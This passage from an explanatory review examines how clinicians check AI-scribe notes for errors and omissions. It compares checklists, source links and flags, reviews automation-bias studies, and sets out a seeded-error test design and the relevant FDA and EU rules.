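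The newer method's written grading rules avoid this mistake. They class a fact as critical if the next clinician might act differently without it, or if leaving it out creates a hidden risk, and they give drug allergies as an example. Written rules also seem to make grading more consistent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between two models was 0.18 without the rules and 0.66 with them, although the two comparisons used different pairs of models and different items. People still disagree about which facts are critical. A physician on the research team regraded ten facts that had triggered flags and at first called only one of them critical. After a second look with more context, the physician called six critical and considered all ten clinically material.

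### A side list, shading or a checklist

A side list puts the missing facts next to the note, for example "Not in the note: penicillin once caused a rash (T4)". It is quick to read and has room for a quotation and a grade. An empty list is dangerous because it looks like an all-clear, even though the best method above missed nearly two thirds of the constructed omissions. "No missing facts found" would be safer wording than "complete".

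Shading the unused passages in the transcript shows each one in context. The simplest version shades every line that no source link points to. In the phone call, this shades only T4, provided that N1 links to both T1 and T2. In a real consultation, it would also shade the greetings and small talk.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, reduce the shading by having a model score each source sentence for importance and for whether the summary covers it. The software highlights a sentence only if it is important enough and poorly enough covered. The researchers set both thresholds together, using labelled examples, to limit the average of

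$$L = \frac{\text{important omissions left unhighlighted}}{\text{all important omissions}}$$

to 15%, with 95% confidence. This guarantee holds only for documents like the labelled ones, and only by the labels' definition of an important omission. When two clinicians supplied their own labels for 15 consultations, the average loss was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's.

CARE highlighted 29% of the sentences in consultation transcripts, but 62% and 66% in two sets of hospital records. In the longer set, that meant 236 of 359 sentences per patient, too many to save a clinician much reading. Bedi and colleagues suggest that better scoring models would help. The labels look like a bigger problem, at least for the longest records. GPT-5 had labelled 61% of the sentences in those records as important and missing from the summaries, and CARE highlighted 91% of them, so about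 five in six highlighted sentences were correct according to the labels. But the summaries were only a tenth as long as the records, so they had no room for that much. Some of the excess is copied text, since about 19% of the highlighted sentences repeated something already highlighted.

A fixed checklist has the same few lines for every patient, such as allergies, current medicines, examination and follow-up tests. Each line needs at least three possible states: in the note, in the source record but missing from the note, and not discussed. For the phone call, the first line would read "Allergies: penicillin rash (T4), missing from the note". Whoever wrote the checklist has already decided that allergies matter, so no model has to rate the rash's importance. "Not discussed" can also prompt the doctor to ask about the missing topic.

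A checklist can't include every fact that might be left out. The scribes in the census also omitted advice to stay off work, and one product repeatedly dropped the diagnosis the doctor had given the patient. None of these studies compared the three layouts, but a short checklist for the most dangerous items, with a side list for other critical facts, would make up for the weaknesses of each. Shading seems better suited to short transcripts than to hospital charts.

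### When the reasoning is missing

A summary can include every treatment and still leave out why the patient received it. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) analysed public Reddit discussions among health professionals in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*. In one discussion, a clinician in inpatient rehabilitation described a well-written AI discharge summary that listed the new medicines but didn't explain an unusual combination of painkillers or the dose of an anticonvulsant. It also didn't mention whether the patient had had a seizure or whether anyone planned to reduce the dose. The medication record already showed which drugs the patient had received, so the summary added little.

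The evidence is thin because Atiku and colleagues could not verify the accounts, and they acknowledge that the finding about missing reasoning rests mainly on this one discussion. But the complaint points to a real weakness in fact lists. A list that breaks the record into single facts would mark "started an anticonvulsant" as present but might never include the reason as a separate fact.

Sometimes the reason isn't in the source record either. As one person in the discussion pointed out, a generated summary can be no better than the notes behind it. Nobody in the phone call gives the reason for the early INR test, so even a complete list of the facts in T1 to T6 would not include it. A checklist could add the line "Reason for early test: not stated", which only the doctor can fill in.

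## Whether these displays help clinicians catch errors

A checklist line about the penicillin rash protects the patient only if the doctor reads it and adds the allergy to the note. A source link helps only if someone opens it and compares the source with the AI-written text. Judging a display requires comparing how many errors clinicians catch with and without it. Researchers have a rough idea of how many clinicians catch without a display, but know much less about how many they catch with one.

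### Reviewing a draft without help

In a simulation published in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians, working unaided, catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a drafted reply to edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of these, according to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, PcMED Project's summary of the study for doctors. At least 13 physicians missed the problem in each of the four drafts, and only one physician fixed them all.

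According to the epocrates summary, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Since they missed the errors in about 67%, they must have edited roughly a quarter of the faulty drafts without correcting the error. A hospital that monitored only whether doctors edit drafts would have counted these as carefully reviewed. Of the 20 physicians, 18 agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 15 that they were safe to use.

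The sample is small, and a physician who has just spoken to a patient may do better than one reading about a stranger. But more than one draft in five was faulty, so the physicians had plenty of chances to become suspicious.

Nobody in the study wrote replies from scratch, so it can't show whether the drafts made the physicians less careful or whether busy people miss such things anyway. An experiment on mammograms gives better evidence that wrong advice does harm. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

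| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The correct suggestions presumably raised the scores in the middle column, so not all of this drop is harm. A comparison with no advice gives a smaller drop. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. On the questions that an AI model got wrong, the clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its predictions. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain some of the difference.

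Both experiments found automation bias in cases that call for judgement. Checking a note is easier in one way, since the transcript contains the answer, but experience probably protects the reader less. A very experienced radiologist can see that a suggested rating looks wrong, but experience can't tell a doctor whether the INR test was on Monday or Friday. *Augmentation or erosion* also raises the concern that fluent text makes automation bias more likely, but the studies it covers did not test this directly.

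### Misses in everyday use

In routine work, nobody knows what share of a note's errors the clinician caught, because nobody knows how many it contained before the clinician signed it. Bergman and colleagues (2026), who all work for a scribe vendor, come closest to an estimate. They tested the vendor's product on 385 consultations across five countries. The main result, as reported by Fox and colleagues, is that clinicians working without aids found errors in 6.2% of the AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes.

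The most pessimistic reading is that the automated reviewer was always right and the clinicians overlooked at least three quarters of the faulty notes. Bergman and colleagues deliberately chose two methods that differ in sensitivity, and changing only an automated reviewer's instructions can multiply the number of notes it flags. If only half of the flagged notes had errors worth correcting, and these included all the ones the clinicians found, the clinicians caught about half of the faulty notes. These clinicians also had the explicit task of judging the notes for errors, and a doctor signing notes at the end of a long day may pay less attention.

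Most data from everyday use record only what clinicians noticed. In the pilot by Taylor and colleagues (2026), physicians left 14.9% of 960 AI-drafted notes unedited and changed a median of 9% of the words. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians, which is hard to explain by differences between the drafts alone. The physicians judged 94.7% of a sample of 356 notes free of significant errors, but a physician who missed an error would have counted that note as clean.

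Surveys have the same weakness. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of British GPs who use such tools reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. A large randomised trial doesn't help either. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared two commercial scribes with usual practice, with 48,349 visits in the two scribe groups. It measured writing time and burnout, and the doctors reported that, on average, they came across clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally".

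### The cardiology trial

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Two general cardiologists assessed each of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease, using the patients' past test results. One of the two, chosen at random, had help from AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google. Subspecialists who didn't know which cardiologist had help found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. They found missing content in 17.8% of assisted and 37.4% of unassisted assessments.

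The cardiologists reported hallucinations in 8.4% of cases and considered them clinically significant in 6.5%. The paper concludes that cardiologists who oversee such a model identify its hallucinations most of the time, but the data can't support this because only the cardiologists reported hallucinations. If a cardiologist believed an invented finding, the case was recorded as having no hallucination.

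The subspecialists' ratings suggest that some problems went uncorrected. The cardiologists thought AMIE had left something out in only about 6.5% of cases, but the subspecialists found important content missing almost three times as often from the assessments the cardiologists produced with its help. The first figure describes AMIE's reports and the second describes the cardiologists' final assessments, so the difference isn't a miss rate. It still gives little reason to think that the cardiologists noticed every omission.

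Conditions for checking were also unusually good, because the cardiologists had the original scans as well as the written reports and could question AMIE directly. When one asked about a heart muscle abnormality that AMIE had made up, AMIE withdrew the finding. But a doctor has to doubt a statement before asking about it, and N4 gives little reason to doubt it.

The fall in errors still matters because it reflects the quality of the final decisions. It shows that a doctor can miss some of a model's mistakes and still do better overall if the model supplies enough good ideas. An AI scribe's correct output does less to make up for its errors, because its purpose is to record what the doctor already said.

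### Full article, retrieved passages or a written explanation

None of the studies so far varied what the reader saw next to the generated text. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, did exactly that. Their participants were general readers, not clinicians. They checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it recommended. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three kinds of support:

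- **Full article.** The participant could scroll through and search the original document.
- **Retrieved passages.** A search program showed the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer.
- **Written explanation.** A language model explained why the answer was appropriate.

There were 15 questions, five per article, and on average 30% of the answers a participant saw were wrong. The model's real answers had all been correct, so the researchers asked it for plausible wrong ones and edited them to match the correct ones in format and detail. For example, the wrong location for a study in Scotland was Alberta, Canada. Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect and rated their confidence. The researchers also recorded how long each decision took and how often participants accepted an answer, and measured trust and workload with a questionnaire.

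Participants checked answers faster with the passages or the explanations than with the full article. With the passages, they judged the answers about as accurately as with the full article. With the explanations, they trusted the AI more, accepted more of its answers and were less likely to detect the wrong ones, but their confidence stayed high.

The researchers instructed the model to justify the answer whether or not it was true, which probably explains part of this result. Some explanations for wrong answers still included objections, which the researchers left in. The experiment therefore tested explanations similar to the rationale for the early INR test, which makes the plan sound sensible whichever day the note gives. It is weaker evidence against an explanation from a checker that looks for contradictions and quotes T6.

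Other experiments have found similar results. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of how people use AI answers. They found that source citations tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without helping people check it.

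Irons and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that over-reliance was worse for complex answers, and they suggest that readers may need the full article to check those. This may be because a wrong answer can include things the article never says. One list of recommendations added limits on hunting permits and a public education campaign to a real proposal about feeding stations. To reject it, a reader has to establish that the article never recommends those additions, which they can't do from three paragraphs. A doctor has the same problem when a note includes an invented examination that nobody mentioned during the call.

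The participants knew that their task was to judge every answer, and nearly a third of the answers were wrong. Clinicians see far fewer errors and have other work to do. They also know medicine, which helps them spot implausible statements but not a wrong weekday. The advantage of passages over explanations seems likely to carry over to clinical work, since it doesn't depend on the subject. The comparison with the full source is less certain to carry over, because a news article takes only minutes to read, while a hospital chart is too long to read in full just to check one sentence.

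A low error rate makes overall accuracy misleading for human readers, as it does for automatic checkers. Let $p$ be the share of statements that are wrong, $a$ the share of correct statements that the reader accepts and $b$ the share of wrong statements that the reader accepts. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-p)\,a + p\,(1-b)$$

Suppose one reader accepts everything, while another accepts 95% of the correct statements and 40% of the wrong ones:

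| Share of statements that are wrong | Accuracy of the reader who accepts everything | Accuracy of the reader who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, as in the CSIRO experiment | 70.0% | 84.5% |
| 1.47%, as in the CREOLA notes | 98.5% | 94.5% |

At the lower error rate, the reader who never checks anything scores higher. A study of realistic notes therefore has to report $a$ and $b$ separately, because automation bias would raise a single accuracy figure.

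### Source links in medical studies

Three tests of displays with links or references used medical records, but they measured different things:

| Display | Readers | Errors in the text | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-to-inspect summaries | 46 clinicians and medical students | None planted | Opinion |
| Heart-failure summaries with references | 8 physicians | None planted | Speed, accuracy of answers, opinion |
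| Traceable Text | 20 patients and other lay readers | Real hallucinations by GPT-4 | Accuracy of answers, speed, opinion |

Parambath and colleagues tested the click-to-inspect tool in half-hour video sessions between November 2023 and January 2024. Participants gave it an average of 86.25 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey about how easy a system is to use. That is a high score, but the authors have a financial interest in the tool, the study had no comparison display, and participants chose how many sentences to check.

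The paper suggests that the links may support "calibrated" trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the text is. To show that, the researchers would have needed to include some bad summaries and see whether trust fell, but they had used clinicians' feedback to refine the summaries beforehand. One participant said that seeing the exact line "makes it much easier to trust the summary", which is good only if the summary is accurate. Participants also liked being able to check just the statements that seemed important or unexpected. This is a sensible way to save time, but clinicians might not check statements that seem routine, such as "chest clear" or an INR test after the weekend, even when they are wrong.

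In the heart-failure study, Verma and colleagues had eight physicians answer 19 questions about each of eight patients, using either the chart alone or the chart and a generated summary. The physicians took an average of 9.45 minutes with the summary and 10.30 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seven of the eight physicians still thought the summaries would save them time.

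Accuracy hardly differed either. By assigned condition, it was 86.7% with access to the summary and 88.1% without, again a difference that could be chance. The paper's abstract instead gives 88.0% with summaries and 86.4% without, but those figures compare questions for which the physicians chose to rely on the summary with questions for which they didn't. Physicians who used the summary more also finished faster, but they chose when to use it, and may have done so most when it was good.

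When the physicians had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. This share fell to 27.6% when they were asked for reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common group of heart drugs. The physicians may have been more careful with a safety question, or the summary may not have had the answer. The study can't isolate the effect of the references because every summary had them. The researchers also didn't measure how many errors the physicians caught.

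Only Kambhamettu and colleagues tested links on text with known errors. Each participant answered four questions, two with links and two without, about medical notes whose GPT-4 summaries contained hallucinations. Some summaries contradicted the note, and others added claims it didn't support. Participants answered 5 of 40 questions correctly without links (12.5%) and 28 of 40 with them (70%). With summaries that experts had verified, the rise from 75% to 90% could have been due to chance. Participants also answered faster with the links.

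This is a very large effect for such a simple display. A correct answer required choosing exactly the right options out of five, so guessing would have succeeded only about 3% of the time. However, the researchers wrote the questions about the point where the summary and the note disagreed, which directed readers to the right place. A doctor reading N1 to N4 has no such guide. Lay readers may also gain more than clinicians because they find the original note harder to search. The result shows that people can use links to resolve a discrepancy once they are looking at it, but it doesn't show that links would prompt a doctor to look for one.

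None of these three studies planted errors in notes and counted how many of them clinicians caught with and without links. Fox and colleagues propose a related study of which errors in their census a signing clinician catches at a realistic reading speed. Researchers could then use the same notes to compare displays.

### Warnings and flags

A general warning is the easiest aid to add, but there is little sign that it works. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice just as readily when they saw the standard warning that it can make mistakes as when they didn't. Another intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements.

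More specific information seems to help more. Descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find errors in tasks from three fields. For a scribe, the description might be "This tool sometimes reports examinations after telephone calls", which would give the doctor a reason to check N3. Blanchard and colleagues also report that highlighting the parts of an answer where a model has low confidence can change what readers do. Most of this research concerns ordinary users, so it shows only that marking a phrase can work in principle.

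A flag can also cause automation bias if the reader accepts it without looking at the evidence. The clinicians who upheld nearly every candidate error from the scribe census may have done this. A study needs some false flags, because if every flag marks a real error, researchers can't distinguish readers who check the flags from those who agree with all of them.

### Withholding wrong advice

Software could go further and hide output it rates as doubtful, as Yan and colleagues propose for sentences with low groundedness scores. Jabbour and colleagues tested this approach with the clinicians who treated respiratory failure. The AI model gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three. After three cases without AI, each clinician saw six more with it. In those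 six cases, 125 randomly chosen clinicians saw all the predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction.

Withholding incorrect predictions restored part of the accuracy the clinicians had lost. But the clinicians left conditions untreated significantly more often than they had without any AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. The researchers point out that in respiratory failure, failing to treat may do more harm than treating unnecessarily.

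The increase in untreated conditions is surprising because the clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a withheld prediction could be positive or negative. Perhaps some still took the missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, particularly when the model had predicted another condition for the same patient. Whatever the reason, they didn't behave like clinicians who had never had an AI model, although computer simulations of withholding usually assume that they would.

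The trial is also close to a best case for the software. Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' true diagnoses, rather than the model's own uncertainty, to decide which predictions to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction and some correct ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld. ClinTrace is much less precise. When it withholds a fifth of the sentences, most of the unsupported ones stay in the text, so readers would get less protection.

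How far the result applies to notes depends on what the reader sees in place of the hidden text. In the trial, clinicians could still see the question of whether to treat pneumonia. If software silently removed N4 from the telephone note, the doctor would see no prompt about the test, and the note would omit the test instead of giving the wrong day for it. Removing N3 would correct the note. A placeholder such as "Follow-up: withheld, see T6" would show the doctor that something was missing and where to look it up, which the clinicians in the trial could not do. The main lesson for text is therefore that withholding can replace one kind of error with another, though the increase in undertreatment may not carry over.

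### Why more trust can be a bad result

Researchers often treat higher trust as a success, and sometimes it is, because a doctor who trusts nothing will rewrite every draft and save no time. Irons and colleagues call this disuse, and they call accepting wrong output misuse. A good display raises trust in accurate notes and lowers it in inaccurate ones. A display that raises trust in both may make the notes less safe, even if it also makes checking easier.

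Suppose that a doctor checks a share $c$ of the statements in a note and notices an error in a checked statement with probability $d$. If the doctor chooses the statements without regard to where the errors are, the share of errors caught is $c \times d$. With invented numbers:

| Display | Statements checked | Errors noticed when checked | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 50% | 60% | 30% |
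| Links, same amount of checking | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Links, more trust and less checking | 30% | 90% | 27% |

The doctor in the last row checks more effectively, finishes sooner and probably likes the display, but catches fewer errors than without links. In this example, the links stop helping once the doctor checks less than a third of the statements. A doctor who checks the riskiest statements first can check fewer and still benefit, if the errors are in those statements.

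The last row could easily rank first in a satisfaction questionnaire. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people choosing a car were more satisfied with a search tool based on a language model even when it led them to less accurate decisions. They argue that satisfaction and confidence are poor substitutes for measuring reliance, and that researchers should record whether people open the sources and revise the answers. Even people who open a source can still miss an error.

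In *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, most physicians described their approach as "trust but verify", but some acknowledged that they probably trusted the scribe more than they should. One assumed that it was accurate even for consultations in languages the physician didn't speak. A link to the transcript would not help that physician check such a note, though it might well make the note look more trustworthy.

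## Choosing and testing a review display

A hospital has to pick a display that suits the errors in its own notes and then test it with its own clinicians. The choice depends on which errors cause harm, who reads the notes and how much time the readers have, so it makes sense to settle those points before looking at products.

### The errors and the reader

Clinicians can find most of a product's typical errors by comparing a sample of its drafts with the transcripts. Official warnings can help them identify others. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analyses 74 documents from regulators, governments and health systems, 13 of which deal directly with AI scribes. The errors they warn about include invented diagnoses, missing or added treatment steps, and "does" in place of "does not". *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* (Atiku and Olakotan, 2026)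 uses Reddit comments to identify another kind of error, attributing a statement to the wrong speaker. One clinician reported that a scribe had recorded a patient's guess about the chance of a cure as the clinician's own estimate.

Each error then needs a severity grade, and the grade depends partly on the clinic. In the telephone consultation, the wrong INR day, the invented chest examination and the missing rash are all major, but "cough 11 days" would be minor. A telephone service should rank invented examinations among the most serious errors, and a clinic that manages warfarin should do the same with wrong test dates.

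The choice of display also depends on whether the reader was at the visit. The doctor who took the call knows that nobody listened to the patient's chest and can delete N3 without looking anything up. The same doctor is less likely to remember the day of the blood test, especially after fifteen other notes to sign. A colleague who takes over the patient's care wasn't on the call, so N3 looks as reliable to them as N2, and they can tell the difference only by checking the source record.

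### Matching the display to the error

| Error | Example | Display | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered fact | N4, the wrong day | Source link | Compare the day with T6 |
| Invented fact | N3, the chest examination | Flag with the evidence | Confirm that the examination never happened |
| Omission | T4, the penicillin rash | Fact list or checklist | Decide whether the fact belongs in the note |

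A doctor who was at the visit probably gains most from a checklist and from links on doses, dates and test results, which are easy to misremember. A reader who is new to the patient also needs flags, and links that open the surrounding text.

Links work only as long as the source exists. According to Atiku, guidance in Manitoba tells adopters to keep scribe data for 30 days, and NHS Scotland wants software to delete it automatically unless there is a legal or operational reason to keep it. Once the data is deleted, a colleague who doubts N4 can't open T6. A hospital that wants links to keep working therefore has to decide with its privacy staff whether it can keep at least the linked lines.

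### A threshold that fits the working day

The flag threshold should depend on how much time the hospital is willing to protect for review. If the software raises $F$ flags a day, each takes $t$ minutes to settle and the doctor has $B$ minutes, the hospital can use the most sensitive setting for which

$$F \times t \le B$$

The table applies this to the three invented checker settings from the discussion of false alarms. It assumes that a doctor signs 20 notes a day, that each note has 29 sentences, that errors occur at the CREOLA rate, and that the doctor needs 15 seconds per flag.

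| Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags per day | Minutes per day | Hallucinations left unflagged per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 122 | 31 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 95% | 35 | 9 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 99% | 11 | 3 | 3.4 |

Ten protected minutes is enough time for the hospital to use the middle setting. It could also use the most sensitive setting only for the dangerous categories, which are doses, allergies, dates and examinations. If these make up a fifth of the sentences, that would produce about 24 flags and take six minutes.

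The assumed 15 seconds per flag should be tested in a short pilot, because the result depends heavily on it. If each flag took 2.4 minutes, as each judgement did in the VeriFact study, the middle setting would take 85 minutes a day.

### A seeded-error test

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 position paper, describes a range of ways to test human oversight, from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist can confirm that a product has source links. To find out whether the links help anyone, the hospital has to plant errors and count how many its clinicians catch:

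1. Have the product draft notes from simulated consultations, and have two clinicians correct the drafts against the transcripts.
2. Plant errors from the hospital's list in some of the notes and leave the others clean.
3. Randomly assign clinicians to review the same notes with or without the display.
4. Give both groups the same time limit, based on how long clinicians spend on a note in practice.
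5. Have two assessors score the final notes without knowing which group they came from.

Correcting the drafts first matters because a careful reader who flagged an error left in a "clean" note would be scored as wrong. Both groups also need the transcript, since without it the unassisted group would be at a disadvantage unrelated to the display.

The share of notes with errors should be realistic, since people search harder when they keep finding mistakes. At the CREOLA rate, 14 notes of 29 sentences contain about six hallucinations. A session could use 14 notes, six with one planted error each and eight without. At three minutes a note, it would last 42 minutes. If all six errors were major, the session would contain more than twice as many major errors as the same number of real notes, so it might somewhat overstate the catch rate. The flags should be realistic too. A checker with 95%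 specificity would raise about 20 false flags in these notes.

Researchers should tell participants to edit and sign each note as usual, because asking them to find errors would make them more alert than they are in clinic. Participants can consent beforehand to a study of documentation and learn about the planted errors afterwards.

Participants in this design have not met the patients. To learn how well doctors check notes of their own visits, the hospital can have them see actors playing patients in the morning and review the draft notes in the afternoon. This costs more, but it is the only version that tests how remembering the visit affects their checking.

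Four outcomes are worth measuring. The first is the share of errors caught, where only a correct repair counts, since a doctor can reword N4 and leave "Monday" in it. The second is the amount of correct text that clinicians wrongly change, perhaps because of a false flag. The others are the minutes spent and the harm-weighted misses,

$$H = \frac{\sum_{e \,\in\, \text{missed}} w_e}{\sum_{e \,\in\, \text{all}} w_e}$$

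where $w_e$ is the weight of error $e$. Suppose two errors are major, with a weight of 10, and four are minor, with a weight of 1. A reader who repairs only the four minor errors catches 67% of the errors, but $H$ is 20/24, or 83%. A reader who repairs only the two major ones catches 33%, and $H$ is 17%. The second reader has protected patients much better. The hospital has to set the weights before the test, or it will be tempted to choose the ones that favour the product it likes.

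### How many clinicians to recruit

Suppose clinicians catch 35% of the errors without the display, close to the third that physicians caught in the experiment with drafted replies, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 55%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (the power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction if there is none. The number of error exposures needed in each group, where one exposure is one clinician reading one planted error, is

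$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[0.35 \times 0.65 + 0.55 \times 0.45\bigr]}{(0.55 - 0.35)^2} \approx 94$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

This formula treats every exposure as independent, but a careful clinician will catch most of the six errors and a hurried one few. If the results for two errors read by the same clinician have a correlation of 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of

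$$1 + (6 - 1) \times 0.1 = 1.5$$

That makes about 140 exposures per group. At six per clinician, the hospital needs 24 clinicians in each group, or 48 in all. The correlation is a guess until someone runs a pilot. If it were 0.3, each group would need 39 clinicians.

It is better to write about two dozen errors and give each clinician a different selection, balanced so that both groups see each error equally often. If every clinician saw the same six errors, the study would measure only how well clinicians catch those six.

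### Errors that the display fails to flag

Some of the planted errors should have no flag, because a real checker misses some too. Readers may come to treat unflagged text as safe and read it less carefully than they would have without the display. An overall catch rate can hide this. In this invented result, the display flags four of each clinician's six errors:

| | Without the display | With the display |
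|---|---|---|
| Four errors that the display flags | 35% caught | 75% caught |
| Two errors that it doesn't flag | 35% caught | 15% caught |
| All six | 35% caught | 55% caught |

The display produces the increase the hospital hoped for, but readers now miss 85% of the errors that the checker misses. If the missed errors include the most dangerous ones, the display could do more harm than good.

The researchers should rotate which errors go unflagged so that the comparison is fair. If the display always missed the same two, those errors might be harder to spot than the others.

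A test with 24 clinicians per group has only 48 unflagged exposures in each group, so it has about a 60% chance of detecting even this large fall from 35% to 15%. An 80% chance would require 39 clinicians per group, or about 180 per group if the fall were only to 25%. Few hospitals can recruit that many, so several that use the same product might pool their results. If a hospital runs the smaller test and finds no significant fall, that doesn't prove that readers stay alert.

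### Usage logs and monitoring after launch

Once the display is in use, the software can record what clinicians click, but the records are easy to over-read:

| What the log records | What it shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor opened the link to T6 | T6 was on the screen | Whether the doctor compared the days |
| The doctor never opened it | The doctor didn't use the link | Whether the doctor remembered the day |
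| The doctor signed without editing | The draft became the final note | Whether the draft was correct or unread |
| The doctor signed a 400-word note after five seconds | The doctor can't have read it all in that time | Whether it contained an error |
| The doctor dismissed 30 flags in 30 seconds | The doctor barely looked at the evidence | Whether the flags were false |

The last two entries are the most useful because they can show that checking did not happen. No log entry can confirm that a clinician checked a note, so a target such as "open at least three links per note" would produce more clicks but perhaps no more checking.

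A monthly audit is safer than planting errors in live notes, because any planted error that the doctor missed would enter a patient's record. Each month, a reviewer takes a random sample of visits and compares the draft, the signed note and the transcript. The reviewer has to finish before the hospital deletes the transcript. The share of errors caught is the number of draft errors that clinicians repaired, divided by the total number of draft errors. At the CREOLA rate, 100 drafts contain about 43 hallucinations, 19 of them major, which is enough to notice a large change over a few months.

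Hospitals need to repeat the audit because products change. Atiku cites a testing report from south-west England that found errors in every tested scribe's summaries and found that accuracy varied over time as suppliers updated their software. Hospitals can't assume that suppliers monitor for this. According to Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns*, an Australian official said that the regulator's review of scribes had found a lack of monitoring controls. After a major update, the hospital should repeat the seeded-error test, because clinicians who have learned where one model tends to make mistakes may look in the wrong places for the next model's.

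The sample should also include enough patients with different accents and languages. One patient on Reddit said that the software often misheard their accent, and that they had a note about HIV after a hospital stay for shingles. Atiku proposes pausing or restricting a tool if one group has a much higher rate of corrections or missed negations. Audited errors are a better basis for such a rule than corrections, since a group whose doctors never check the notes will have very few corrections.

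Finally, someone has to decide when an error in a signed note becomes a reportable incident. Atiku found that guidance on scribes rarely specifies this. One simple rule would be to report every major error the audit finds.

### What the rules require

Official guidance on AI scribes makes the clinician's check the main safeguard. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health expects clinicians to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete". But Atiku found few documents that specify how long a careful review should take. The professional standards also leave open whether clinicians should compare the note with their memory, the transcript or the recording. Ontario's privacy commissioner gives more practical instructions, requiring software to mark unreviewed text and block its disclosure until someone reviews it.

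Atiku uses the term "drafting fiction" for the convention that generated text counts as provisional until a clinician approves it. Atiku thinks the convention is useful, but that without time and support for the review it mainly moves liability to the clinician. Atiku coded the documents alone. The sample excluded advice from membership bodies such as the British Medical Association, so more detailed instructions may exist elsewhere.

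The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains when software that supports clinical decisions is not a device. To be excluded by law, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a professional's decisions about care. It must also aim to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. This matters most for tools that do more than record a visit, such as a chart summary that suggests a treatment.

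The FDA recommends showing the relevant facts about the patient, including what is missing, without overloading the reader. Source links and lists of missing information fit that advice well. The FDA doesn't accept software for urgent decisions under this exemption, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendations. It also counts failing to act because the software gave no prompt as a form of automation bias. The unflagged errors in the seeded-error test measure this bias.

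However, the exemption depends on what the developer intends the software to do, and the FDA says only that developers may need usability testing in some cases. A product could therefore qualify before anyone has shown that clinicians catch its mistakes. The FDA finalized this guidance in January 2026, but its recommendations are not binding. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess and monitor devices that use generative AI, which may lead to firmer expectations.

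The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires suppliers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. AI-enabled medical devices remain within the high-risk rules if an outside body has to assess them before sale, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. These duties don't apply yet, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 August 2028 as the new starting date for AI in regulated products.

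Many scribes may not fall under these oversight duties. A system can be high-risk if it is a medical device or the safety component of one, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrows the second category. Its recitals exclude from it systems whose only purpose is user assistance, efficiency or convenience. A scribe sold only to save time could therefore be exempt, unless it is itself a medical device. A checker sold as protection against dangerous errors might still be covered if it is part of a medical device.

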